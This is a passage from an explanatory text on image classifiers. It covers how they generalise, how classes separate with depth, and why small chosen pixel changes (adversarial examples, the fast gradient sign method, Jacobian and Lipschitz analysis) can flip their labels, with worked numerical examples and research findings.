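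These names describe only what activates a channel most. *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning* (Meir, Tzach and colleagues, 2024) measured which labels each filter favours and found a small cluster of labels, plus some unrelated ones that act as noise. The clusters become sharper from layer to layer. So a "dog face" channel is better thought of as weak evidence for several classes, which later matrices combine with other evidence.

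Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over pictures to test which parts affect the final answer. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball in the picture was still visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the label depended most on the wheel.

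### Why it works on new photographs

Training succeeds with 50,000 examples because photographs fill very little of the 3,072-dimensional cube of possible images. Learning an arbitrary function on that cube from so few examples should be hopeless, since measuring it at the corners alone would take 2³⁰⁷² measurements.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many independent variables are needed to describe the pictures in a collection. The method treats each picture as a point and uses how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from it. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions. The distances from each picture to its nearest neighbours therefore give an estimate of d.

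| Collection | Numbers per picture | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

The ranges come from varying the number of neighbours between 3 and 20, which alone nearly doubles some of the estimates. The method also assumes that pictures are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood, which nobody can check directly. So Pope and colleagues tested the method on pictures from an image generator with only ten adjustable inputs, and the estimates were around ten.

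They then trained an 18-layer ResNet to tell two dog breeds apart in generated pictures. The more of the generator's inputs they let vary, the more training pictures the network needed to reach a given accuracy. Resizing the pictures, from 16 pixels on a side up to 256, made almost no difference. The relationship was weaker for real photographs, and they concluded that other properties of the pictures matter too.

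Test pictures also closely resemble training pictures. CIFAR-10's test set is a random selection from the same pool, so what a network learns about how the training pictures vary mostly applies to the test pictures. Memorising individual pictures helps much less. When Zeiler and Fergus enlarged several layers of their network, its error on the training pictures fell from 33.1 to 10.0 percent, but its error on test pictures fell only from 38.4 to 38.3 percent.

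Pictures of the same thing can differ by slight stretching, as if printed on a rubber sheet. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's response to such stretching, by about one pixel, with its response to random noise of the same L2 size. The paper defines R as the squared change in output from stretching divided by the squared change from noise. R was about 1 before training. Training lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in good networks but raised it in a small fully connected network.

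Across 15 kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, the error on test pictures was close to 0.2 × √R, so an R of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 2 percent. The response to stretching alone did not track the error well. R can be low either because stretching has little effect or because noise has a large effect, so a low R doesn't mean a network is steady in general.

### How classes separate with depth

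The final matrix can draw only flat boundaries between classes, so the earlier layers have to arrange the pictures in a way that flat boundaries can handle. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how this happens layer by layer. (This is Hangfeng He, not the Kaiming He who introduced ResNets.) After each layer they calculated

D = trace(S_w S_b⁺)

where S_w describes how the pictures of a class spread around their class average, S_b describes how the class averages spread around the overall average, and ⁺ marks a kind of inverse that also works for matrices without an ordinary one. With a single hidden value, D is just the first variance divided by the second. If one class has the values 1 and 3 and another has 7 and 9, the class averages are 2 and 8. The variance within classes is 1, the variance between them is 9, and D is about 0.11.

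He and Su found that, late in training, each layer multiplies D by roughly the same factor. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, the factor was 0.818. D therefore halves about every three and a half layers, and after 19 layers it is about 2 percent of its value for the raw pixels. Before training, D follows no such pattern and may even grow with depth. The pattern also appears in AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and in ResNets if D is measured after each block. More layers do not always help, since the 20-layer networks ended with a higher D than the 8-layer ones. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) finds that the spread within classes also shrinks at a geometric rate in trained networks made only of linear layers, so this kind of compression does not require a nonlinear step.

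A different measurement, on ImageNet pictures, also shows that classes become easier to separate. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) treated the pictures of one class as a cloud of points and followed 50 such clouds at a time through AlexNet. The clouds' effective dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 near the end, though not steadily. Their radius, relative to the distance between clouds, fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. At the pixel level, the clouds were about as hard to separate as random groups of points. The same network with random weights made them hardly any easier to separate, so most of the separation comes from training.

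He and Su's law describes how a network separates its training pictures, which it might do by memorising them. Zeiler and Fergus provide a check with new pictures. They kept their ImageNet network fixed up to a chosen layer, trained a linear classifier on that layer's values using other photo collections, and tested it on pictures from those collections that they had left out of training.

| Layers kept | Accuracy on Caltech-101 | Accuracy on Caltech-256 |
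|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

The whole network reached only 46.5 percent accuracy when it was trained from scratch on Caltech-101, with 30 pictures per class. The features learned from ImageNet evidently carry over to other photographs.

If training continues after the network labels every training picture correctly, the last layer approaches a regular arrangement called neural collapse. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) defines this as an arrangement in which the network's representations of the pictures in each class move towards a single point, and these points are equally far apart. Each row of the final matrix lines up with the point for its class, so the network picks the class whose average is nearest.

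### Clean accuracy of standard networks

Standard networks have become much more accurate on ImageNet since AlexNet. The figures below, collected in *MAPS* (2026), are for networks trained on ImageNet alone.

| Network | Learned numbers | Clean accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.1 million | 56.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 69.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 76.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 88.6 million | 84.1% |

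The largest network in *ViT-5* (2026), a vision transformer also trained on ImageNet alone, reaches 86.0 percent. Extra training pictures raise the figure. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3 percent for a network trained on other collections, with only a linear classifier trained on ImageNet. The best result Bunzel lists is 91.0 percent, from 2022. In *OmniVec*, Srivastava and Sharma (2023) trained one network on images, video, sound, text and 3D data. The supplement to *OmniVec* (2024) reports 92.4 percent for this network after further training on the task.

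*Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) shows that a network with one hidden layer of 21 units stays below 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bunzel gives 93.0 percent for ResNet-18 and a median of 98.9 percent for the published results, with 99.5 percent for the best single entry. *Efficient Adaptive Ensembling for Image Classification* (2022) reports 99.61 percent for two networks combined, or about 39 mistakes in 10,000 images.

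Small differences between the best networks' scores on ImageNet mean little, because many of its labels are wrong. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators relabelled 31,250 of the test pictures. They rejected the original label for about 14 percent and found objects from more than one class in 38 percent. EVA-02, the most accurate network in the comparison, scored 90.1 percent on the original labels and 90.0 percent on the new ones, but only 84.4 percent of its answers were right under both. So on nearly 6 percent of the pictures, its answer matched an original label that the annotators had rejected. It had probably learned the same labelling errors from the training set, since the loss compares a network's answer only with the label supplied.

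### What the objective leaves out

Written out in full, the quantity that training lowers is

(loss(x₁, y₁) + loss(x₂, y₂) + … + loss(xₙ, yₙ)) / n

Each term of the loss is computed from one training picture. The loss has no term for x₁ + r, where x₁ is a training picture and r is a small perturbation, so two networks can have the same loss but behave very differently on images close to the training pictures.

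The single-layer classifier from the worked example can become much easier to fool without any change in its training loss. After 100 steps its "left" row is (2.45, −2.45, 2.45, −2.45), and its margin on the first picture is 1.96. If every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, that amount has to reach 0.1 to change the label, which turns the picture uniform grey. Adding (60, 0, −60, 0) to the "left" row leaves every logit and the loss unchanged, because in each training picture the two left pixels are equal. But lowering the top left pixel by 0.02 and raising the bottom left one by 0.02 now changes the "left" logit by −2.4, which is enough to flip the label. Test pictures whose two left pixels were also equal would not reveal the problem either.

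Gradient descent would not have produced those large weights if the weights had started at zero. Each update adds multiples of the training pictures to the rows, so it cannot create a pattern that has no overlap with any of them. For the same reason, it can't remove such a pattern if the random starting weights contain one. But many training programs also shrink all the weights slightly at each step, which would gradually remove it. The example proves only that these weights don't affect the objective, and experiments are needed to find out whether real networks acquire similar ones.

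A low loss does not guarantee that an image is far from a boundary either. Doubling all the weights of the original classifier doubles its margin and cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. It also doubles the effect of every perturbation, so the smallest change that flips the label is still 0.1.

Engineers add some neighbouring pictures to the training set, usually by cropping or mirroring the originals, but these are still ordinary photographs. Pope and colleagues' highest estimate suggests that CIFAR-10 pictures vary in about 26 ways. If so, roughly 3,000 of the 3,072 independent directions around any picture lead to images that a camera would be unlikely to record. The training set contains almost no such images, and the standard objective does not constrain how the network labels them.

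## Why tiny changes to many pixels add up

Training does not specify how a network should label images that differ slightly from a photograph, but anyone who has the weights can calculate how it does label them. In a network built from ReLU layers, a single matrix gives exactly how every logit responds to a small enough change in the pixels. That matrix leads to a formula for the smallest change that alters the label, and it helps explain why a faint pattern can affect the logits more than heavy noise.

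### The local matrix of a ReLU network

Call a hidden unit active for a given picture if its input is positive, so that ReLU keeps it. Let D be a square matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for every active unit and zeros everywhere else. For this picture, multiplying by D does exactly what ReLU does. A network with three weight matrices computes

W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

and putting D₁ and D₂ in place of the two ReLUs turns this into

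(W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃)

The second bracket does not contain x, so it is a constant vector c. The same steps work for any number of layers L and give

logits = Jx + c, with J = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} … D₁W₁

The local matrix, or Jacobian, J has one row per class and one column per pixel value, so an ImageNet network's J has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which logit i changes as pixel value j changes, so row i is the input gradient of logit i. Subtracting one row from another gives the input gradient of the difference between the corresponding logits.

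Layers without ReLU collapse into a single matrix that applies to every picture. ReLU layers also collapse, but into a matrix that depends on which units the picture activates. Pictures that share a set of active units form a linear region, a flat-walled piece of the cube of possible images. At each wall between regions, some unit's input is exactly zero.

The 2 by 2 network has only three linear regions. Both units depend on the same quantity, u = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, which is the brightness of the left column minus that of the right. The first unit is active when u is above 0, and the second when u is below 0.5.

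| Region | Active units | "Left" row of J | "Right" row of J | "Left" logit minus "right" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u below 0 | second | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (−5, 5, −5, 5) | 5u − 2.5 |
| u from 0 to 0.5 | both | (5, −5, 5, −5) | (−5, 5, −5, 5) | 10u − 2.5 |
| u above 0.5 | first | (5, −5, 5, −5) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 5u |

The logits do not jump at a wall, since the two formulas agree there, but their rate of change does.

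Convolution, average pooling and skip connections fit into the product unchanged. With max pooling, the position of the largest entry in each block must also stay the same throughout a region. Vision transformers have no linear regions, because GELU and softmax are curved everywhere. They still have a Jacobian at every picture, but it gives the exact effect of a change only in the limit as the change shrinks to zero.

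### The smallest change that flips a linear score

Suppose there are two classes and the difference between their logits is s(x) = g·x + c, where g is the gradient of s with respect to x. The network picks the first class when s(x) is positive, and s(x) is then the margin. Adding a perturbation r to x changes s by g·r, so the classes tie when g·r = −s(x).

If no pixel value may change by more than ε, pixel i can lower the score by at most ε|gᵢ|, by moving against the sign of gᵢ. All the pixels together can lower it by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|), where d is the number of pixel values. The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of g. Setting the total equal to the margin gives

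smallest L-infinity size = margin / (L1 norm of g)

If the limit is on the L2 size instead, the best perturbation of a given length points exactly opposite to g, and it lowers the score by its length times the L2 norm of g. So

smallest L2 size = margin / (L2 norm of g)

For example, take g = (3, −4, 0, 0) and a margin of 0.5. The L1 norm is 7, so lowering the first pixel and raising the second by about 0.071 each is enough. The L2 norm is 5, so the shortest change, (−0.06, 0.08, 0, 0), has length 0.1. It changes the second pixel more because that pixel is weighted more heavily.

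With more than two classes, the calculation has to cover every class other than the top one, and the smallest result is the one to use. The class that gives this result is not always the one with the second-highest logit, because a class with a lower logit may have a steeper gradient.

### Breaking the 2 by 2 network

The picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4) has u = 0.4, so both units are active and the margin is 1.5. The gradient of the logit difference is (5, −5, 5, −5) − (−5, 5, −5, 5) = (10, −10, 10, −10). Its L1 norm is 40, so a change of 1.5 / 40 = 0.0375 per pixel removes the margin. Darkening the left column and brightening the right by this amount makes both hidden values 0.25, and the logits tie.

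Changing each pixel by 0.04, about ten steps out of 255, produces the picture (0.56, 0.44, 0.56, 0.44). The logits are 1.2 and 1.3, so the network returns "right", although the left column is still brighter by 0.12. A correct rule would return "left" for any such change below 0.1, the point at which every pixel reaches 0.5. The network switches to "right" sooner because its bias puts the tie at u = 0.25 instead of u = 0.

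Now suppose each pixel moves up or down by 0.04 at random. There are 16 equally likely combinations of signs.

| Combinations out of 16 | u afterwards | "Left" logit minus "right" logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | −0.1 | right |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.7 | left |
| 6 | 0.40 | 1.5 | left |
| 4 | 0.48 | 2.3 | left |
| 1 | 0.56 | 2.8 | left |

Only the combination that moves every pixel against the sign of its gradient entry flips the label. The opposite combination, in the last row, widens the margin. In the 14 mixed combinations, the effects of some pixel changes counteract those of the others.

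In the last row, the local matrix predicts a difference of 3.1, but the true value is 2.8 because u has passed 0.5 and the second unit has switched off. The error is larger for the mirror image (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6). Its margin is 4.5 and the L1 norm of its gradient is 20, so the formula predicts that the label will flip at a change of 0.225 per pixel. But after a change of 0.1 the first unit switches on and the gradient doubles, so the label flips at 0.1625. The formula is exact only if the change stays inside one linear region.

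### Chosen changes against random ones

Random signs match the worst pattern fairly often when there are four pixels, but practically never come close to it when there are thousands. Suppose all d entries of g have the same size m, some positive and some negative, and every pixel value moves by ε. If every pixel value moves in the harmful direction, the effects add up to εmd. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical (root mean square) total is εm√d. The chosen change therefore moves the score √d times as far as a typical random change of the same size per pixel.

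| Picture | Pixel values (d) | √d |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 |

Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture has a margin of 10 and every entry of g has a size of 0.104. Changing one pixel value from zero to full brightness shifts the score by about 0.1, or one percent of the margin. Moving all 3,072 values by 8 steps out of 255, each in its harmful direction, shifts the score by 0.104 × 3,072 × 8/255, or about 10, which is the whole margin. If the directions are random, the typical shift is 0.18.

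Real gradients have entries of different sizes, which lowers the ratio. If the entries follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 0.8√d, or 22, 44 and 310 for the three kinds of picture. If only k pixels matter, all equally, it is √k. For perturbations of equal L2 length, the ratio is √d whatever the entries are, as long as the random perturbation is equally likely to point in any direction.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example using artificial data with 2,500 pixel values. A chosen change with an L2 size of 0.1 defeats the linear classifier, while random noise has to be at least 15 times as large to do so. The factor is smaller than √2,500 = 50 because noise counts as harmful in the paper once one draw in a hundred changes the label, and one draw in a hundred moves the score at least 2.3 times as far as a typical draw. The 2013 MNIST experiments,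 in which faint chosen changes did more damage than heavy noise, also fit this pattern.

An attacker also doesn't need to choose every pixel freely. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can use only combinations of m randomly drawn patterns. For a linear classifier, this restriction makes the smallest successful change about √(d/m) times as large. If m is one percent of d, the attacker loses 99 percent of the available directions, but the change only has to be about ten times as large.

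### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) turned this arithmetic into a general explanation, arguing that small changes can defeat networks because the networks are too linear. Until then, researchers had usually suspected that deep networks were so strongly nonlinear that tiny pockets of error were scattered throughout their input space.

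An 8-bit image file discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer for two pictures that differ by less than that at every pixel. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that a linear score cannot guarantee this. However small the limit on each pixel's change, the total effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, and with enough pixels it exceeds any fixed margin. The paper compares this to "accidental steganography" (steganography is the practice of hiding a message in a picture), because the classifier responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if everything else in the picture is far more prominent.

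On this account, deep networks have the same problem because their designers deliberately keep them nearly linear, which makes them easier to train. ReLU is linear on either side of zero. Designers usually tune even sigmoid units, whose output flattens at both ends, to work in their nearly linear middle section.

If that is right, a very crude attack should succeed. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and changes every pixel value by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

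x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Backpropagation computes the gradient, with one last multiplication by the transpose of W₁. For the 2 by 2 picture, the gradient is (−1.8, 1.8, −1.8, 1.8). With ε = 0.04, the method produces the same picture as before, (0.56, 0.44, 0.56, 0.44), and the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.74. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other change of the same L-infinity size raises the loss more. The attack takes one forward and one backward calculation, whereas the search used in 2013 needed many of each.

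| Network | Test pictures | ε | Error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (one matrix, two classes) | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier (one matrix, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression misclassified 1.6 percent of unaltered digits. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so maxout networks also consist of linear pieces.

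An ε of 0.25 is about 64 steps out of 255 at every pixel, which anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so a classifier should cope with any change under 0.5, and that people still read the altered digits easily. This is a fair criticism of the classifier, but the change can reach an L2 size of 7, about four times that of the changes chosen in 2013. These MNIST results therefore show little about invisible changes. A photograph altered for GoogLeNet is better evidence, because a change the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image was enough to change its label.

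Besides the error rates, they had evidence from moving one picture of a 4 steadily along the gradient-sign direction. The ten logits of a maxout network followed visibly straight segments, and the wrong labels held over long stretches rather than appearing only at finely scattered points. Networks trained with random noise of ±0.25 added to every pixel still misclassified 86.2 percent of the attacked digits, as one would expect if random noise mostly cancels out and so does little to prepare a network for the harmful pattern.

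"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose score is high only near a stored pattern and falls in every direction away from it. The attack raised the network's error to 55.4 percent, but its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2 percent, compared with 60.6 percent on clean pictures. So a strongly nonlinear model can lose confidence when a picture is strange. However, the RBF network classifies poorly, and attempts to train deeper models of this kind had high error even on the training pictures.

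### Does the number of pixels matter?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the argument about dimension unconvincing. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, adding pixels increases the effect of the perturbation, g·r, and the score of the picture, g·x, at the same rate. Their ratio stays constant, so a larger picture should be no easier to attack.

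They tested this by enlarging pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, interpolating between the original pixels and adding a little noise. The linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7 percent at both sizes. Fooling it on 99 percent of the digits took a change with an L2 size of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, even though the large pictures have 51 times as many pixels.

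They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and solid black or solid white on the right. A trained linear classifier ignores the left half and gives equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person would also call that picture halfway between the classes.

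High dimension explains why random noise is so harmless compared with a chosen change, but it doesn't explain why the chosen change can be so small. In this example, the right half has 5,000 pixels, so if each has a weight of 1, the score is 0 for one class and 5,000 for the other, with the boundary at 2,500. A chosen change must move every one of those pixels by 0.5 to reach the boundary. Changes of the same size with random signs would shift the score by only about 35, roughly a seventieth as much. That gap is as large as the square-root rule predicts, yet the classifier is very robust, because even a chosen change must be large to defeat it.

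*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) starts from different weights and concludes instead that larger pictures should be easier to attack, by a factor of √d. Engineers give a unit with more inputs smaller starting weights, typically about 1/√d for d inputs, so that its output stays in the same range. A chosen change then moves the output in proportion to d × 1/√d = √d, which corrects the linear growth in Goodfellow and colleagues' formula. The output for an ordinary picture does not grow, because random weights have no tendency to line up with it.

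Which side is right depends on how closely the weights match the images. If the weights form a clean template of the class, as in Tanay and Griffin's classifier, the image's score grows as fast as the perturbation's effect as the number of pixels increases. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the score grows more slowly. A trained network should lie somewhere between these extremes, and only experiments can show where.

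Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 64, 128 and 256 pixels on a side by copying pixels, which adds no information, and trained networks with the same number of weights for each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the networks became easier to attack as the pictures grew. Even after ordinary training, the average L1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels. One likely reason is that copied pixels always match during training, so training does little to determine how the weights should vary among them, while an attacker can change each copy separately. The trend hardly changed when they repeated the test with 256-pixel ImageNet pictures shrunk to smaller sizes, rather than small pictures enlarged by copying. Training on perturbed pictures weakened the trend and, when strong enough, removed it.

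Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran a broader test with real photographs. They shrank large pictures to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels on a side and trained 16 networks at each size, including some with defences. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90 percent of the pictures it had classified correctly.

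When an image grows from 64 to 400 pixels on a side, its number of pixel values grows 39-fold. The mean squared change needed to fool a network would stay the same under the constant ratio and fall 39-fold under the square-root rule. For the most robust network at each size, it fell about 6-fold on food photographs and more than 20-fold on pictures from ten image generators, where the task was to name the generator. For an undefended ResNet-50, it fell 8-fold and 132-fold on the same two collections. Larger pictures were clearly easier to attack, but how much easier depended so heavily on the task that neither rule describes the effect.

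Some of the effect can arise without any difference in a network's matrices. One of the designs resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to the same frozen vision transformer, followed by a small trained classifier. On the food pictures, the change needed to fool its undefended version still fell more than 6-fold as the original pictures got larger. Enlarging a 64-pixel picture smooths any perturbation of it, so an attacker can't use the fine patterns that are possible with a 400-pixel picture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

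### How far the straight line holds

The linear explanation also assumes that the local matrix approximates the network well all the way from a picture to its adversarial example. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this assumption with an exact method in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. The method follows the straight line between two pictures and marks every point where a first-layer unit switches on or off. Between neighboring marks, the first layer's output also moves along a straight line, so the same procedure can be repeated for each later layer up to the logits. This produces a complete list of the linear regions that the line between the pictures passes through.

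On the line from the 2 by 2 picture to its mirror image, the list would have two regions, with one mark at uniform grey. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that in trained networks, the line from a picture to its gradient-sign counterpart crosses many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. For an ordinarily trained network, the median was 1.36 times as many, but the random line crossed at least as many regions for about a quarter of the pictures.

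They argue that this refutes the linear explanation, which they read as requiring both pictures to lie in the same region. They concede that the explanation doesn't strictly need the pictures to share a region, because neighbouring regions could have almost the same gradient. So they compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the path to the other picture, and the average error was above 250 percent.

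This may matter less than it seems, for the same reason that random noise matters little. Suppose the gradient at some point along the line is the original gradient plus an unrelated random vector 2.5 times as long. The chosen change still lines up with the original part at every pixel, while its effects on the random part mostly cancel. If there are 3,072 pixel values and the vectors' entries follow a bell curve, the random part would typically alter the rate at which the score falls by only about 6 percent. Nobody has shown that the actual differences between the gradients are random in this way, but later work has directly measured the score, which is what matters for the attack.

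In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how large a change can be before a network stops following its local matrix. They tested seven image encoders (networks without the final matrix of classes) on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They counted a departure when the squared length of the response was off by about 10 percent, or when its direction agreed too poorly with the prediction. Along random directions, the median departure occurred between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, where one grey level is an average (root mean square) change of one step out of 255. Rounding a picture to whole steps already causes an error of about 0.29 grey levels.

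Beyond that point, random changes at first move the output further than predicted, while changes chosen along the direction to which the local matrix is most sensitive move it much less than predicted. For a chosen change of just over one grey level, the squared length of the response was at most 3.2 percent of the predicted value, so the response was less than a fifth as long as predicted. Extending the straight-line prediction to 8/255 would therefore greatly overstate the damage.

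But ordinary networks fail long before that. Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested an attack called DeepFool. It uses the smallest-L2-change formula to calculate a step from the current picture, takes that step with 2 percent added, recalculates the local matrix and repeats until the label changes. If the network were linear over that distance, the first step would always succeed. Across four ImageNet classifiers, it succeeded for only 8.5 to 39.4 percent of the pictures. These first steps had a median size of 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels, and the difference between the two scores changed by 66 to 94 percent of the predicted amount. The steps were usually in the right direction but a little too short. Even where the first step went more than ten times as far as the departure point, DeepFool needed a median of only three or four steps.

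A single gradient-sign step gives similar results. Another method, ODIN, uses one such step, of 0.357 grey levels, to help detect unfamiliar images. The logarithm of ODIN's score changed by 31 to 64 percent of the predicted amount, and in the predicted direction for at least 97.8 percent of the images.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested an attack on a small convolutional network that classified unaltered pictures of clothing with 91.61 percent accuracy. The attack took 20 small gradient-sign steps, each followed by a correction that kept every pixel value within 0.1 of the original. After the attack, the network classified none of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. In a sample of 3,000, most of the failures came right after the first step, although each attack began from a randomly altered picture, so the starting noise may have caused part of the damage. The gradient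 changed direction as the attack went on, but the later steps were rarely needed to cause an error.

The prediction is as accurate as it is partly because the change is spread over many pixels. By contrast, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses the local matrix to find the perturbation with the smallest sum of absolute pixel changes. Minimizing this sum concentrates the perturbation on the few pixels with the largest gradient entries and changes them drastically. In the paper's worked example, the altered image falls in a different linear region, where the original label still has the highest score.

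### The size of the gradient

These tests show that networks are not exactly linear and that a large number of pixels does not make a classifier fragile. A narrower version of the linear explanation still holds. Near an ordinary photograph, the gradient gives a pattern of pixel changes whose thousands of small effects add up, and the network's response stays close enough to linear for a few steps along such patterns to change the label. The size of the smallest change that works depends on the margin and the size of the gradient.

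Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the role of gradient size by training CIFAR-10 networks of the same design with different gradient penalties or on perturbed images. They then attacked each network with changes of 0.005 per pixel value, a little over one step out of 255. When they plotted the share of labels that the attack changed against the average norm of the loss gradient, the networks fell close to a single curve regardless of training method.

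That relationship holds among networks with comparable margins. It can fail otherwise, because multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the loss gradient without changing any label. In the same experiments, the gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images as training went on. The difference grew with image size, again roughly as √d. Training had flattened the loss around the images it used, but not around new ones.

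The length of the linear stretch does not seem to matter most, because it barely changed in one series of networks trained to resist attacks. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the response of ResNet-50 networks trained against increasingly strong perturbations. Along random directions, the departure point stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels, close to its value in the ordinary network, while the response predicted by the local matrix became about 40 times smaller. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear regions along the same distance in networks trained to resist attacks, but a count of regions is a poor measure of how much the gradient changes between them.

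## How a change grows or shrinks from layer to layer

The local matrix of a ReLU network is a product of weight matrices with some units switched off, so its size depends on how much each layer enlarges or shrinks the change that reaches it. The first layer turns a change in pixel values into a change in hidden values, which may be larger or smaller. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can enlarge a change gives an upper limit on how much the whole network can enlarge a change to any image.

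### Singular values

Let A be the matrix with rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25). It turns the change (0.03, 0.03) into (0.06, 0.06) and the change (0.03, −0.03) into (0.015, −0.015). Both changes start with an L2 size of about 0.042, but A doubles the first and halves the second. Any other change is a mixture of these two patterns, so A multiplies its size by a factor between 0.5 and 2. For (0.03, 0), the factor is about 1.46.

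The numbers 2 and 0.5 are the singular values of A. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values are the factors by which it lengthens or shortens them. The largest one is the spectral norm, written ‖A‖. If ‖r‖ is the L2 size of a change r, then

‖Ar‖ ≤ ‖A‖ × ‖r‖

and the two sides are equal when r points in the most stretched direction.

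In the 2 by 2 network, the first matrix W₁ has only one singular value above zero. It turns the pattern (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), of length 1, into (2, −2), of length 2.83. It maps any pattern perpendicular to that one, such as a uniform brightening, to zero. The second matrix is 5 times the identity, so it multiplies every length by 5.

### A bound for the whole network

Suppose a layer receives x + r instead of x. The bias cancels when we subtract the two results, so the inputs to ReLU differ by Wr, which has length at most ‖W‖ × ‖r‖. ReLU cannot increase this length because it cannot increase the difference in any entry. If an entry is positive both times, its difference is unchanged. If it is negative both times, both outputs are zero and the difference vanishes. If it is 0.3 the first time and −0.2 the second, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so the difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3.

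The next layer receives a change of at most that length, and the argument repeats. For k layers,

change in the logits ≤ ‖W_k‖ × … × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖ × ‖r‖

A number that limits the output change in this way is called a Lipschitz constant, and L stands for the Lipschitz constant of the logits. For the 2 by 2 network, the product is 2.83 × 5, or about 14.1. Some changes reach this limit when both hidden units are active, so the product is the smallest possible L for this network.

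In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues calculated AlexNet's norms as 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The product of all eight is about 790,000. The perturbations that made AlexNet classify images as "ostrich" had an average L2 size of about 2.5, so this bound would allow them to move the logits by about two million. By comparison, a margin of only 10 between the top two logits makes the top class 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up.

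The figure covers only the weight matrices. Max pooling cannot enlarge a difference if its blocks are separate, but AlexNet's blocks overlap, so one changed value can appear in several outputs. AlexNet also has a normalisation step, which needs its own factor. A fully strict bound would therefore be even larger. Szegedy and colleagues warned that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one proves that none lies within some distance of a picture.

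### Why the product overstates the danger

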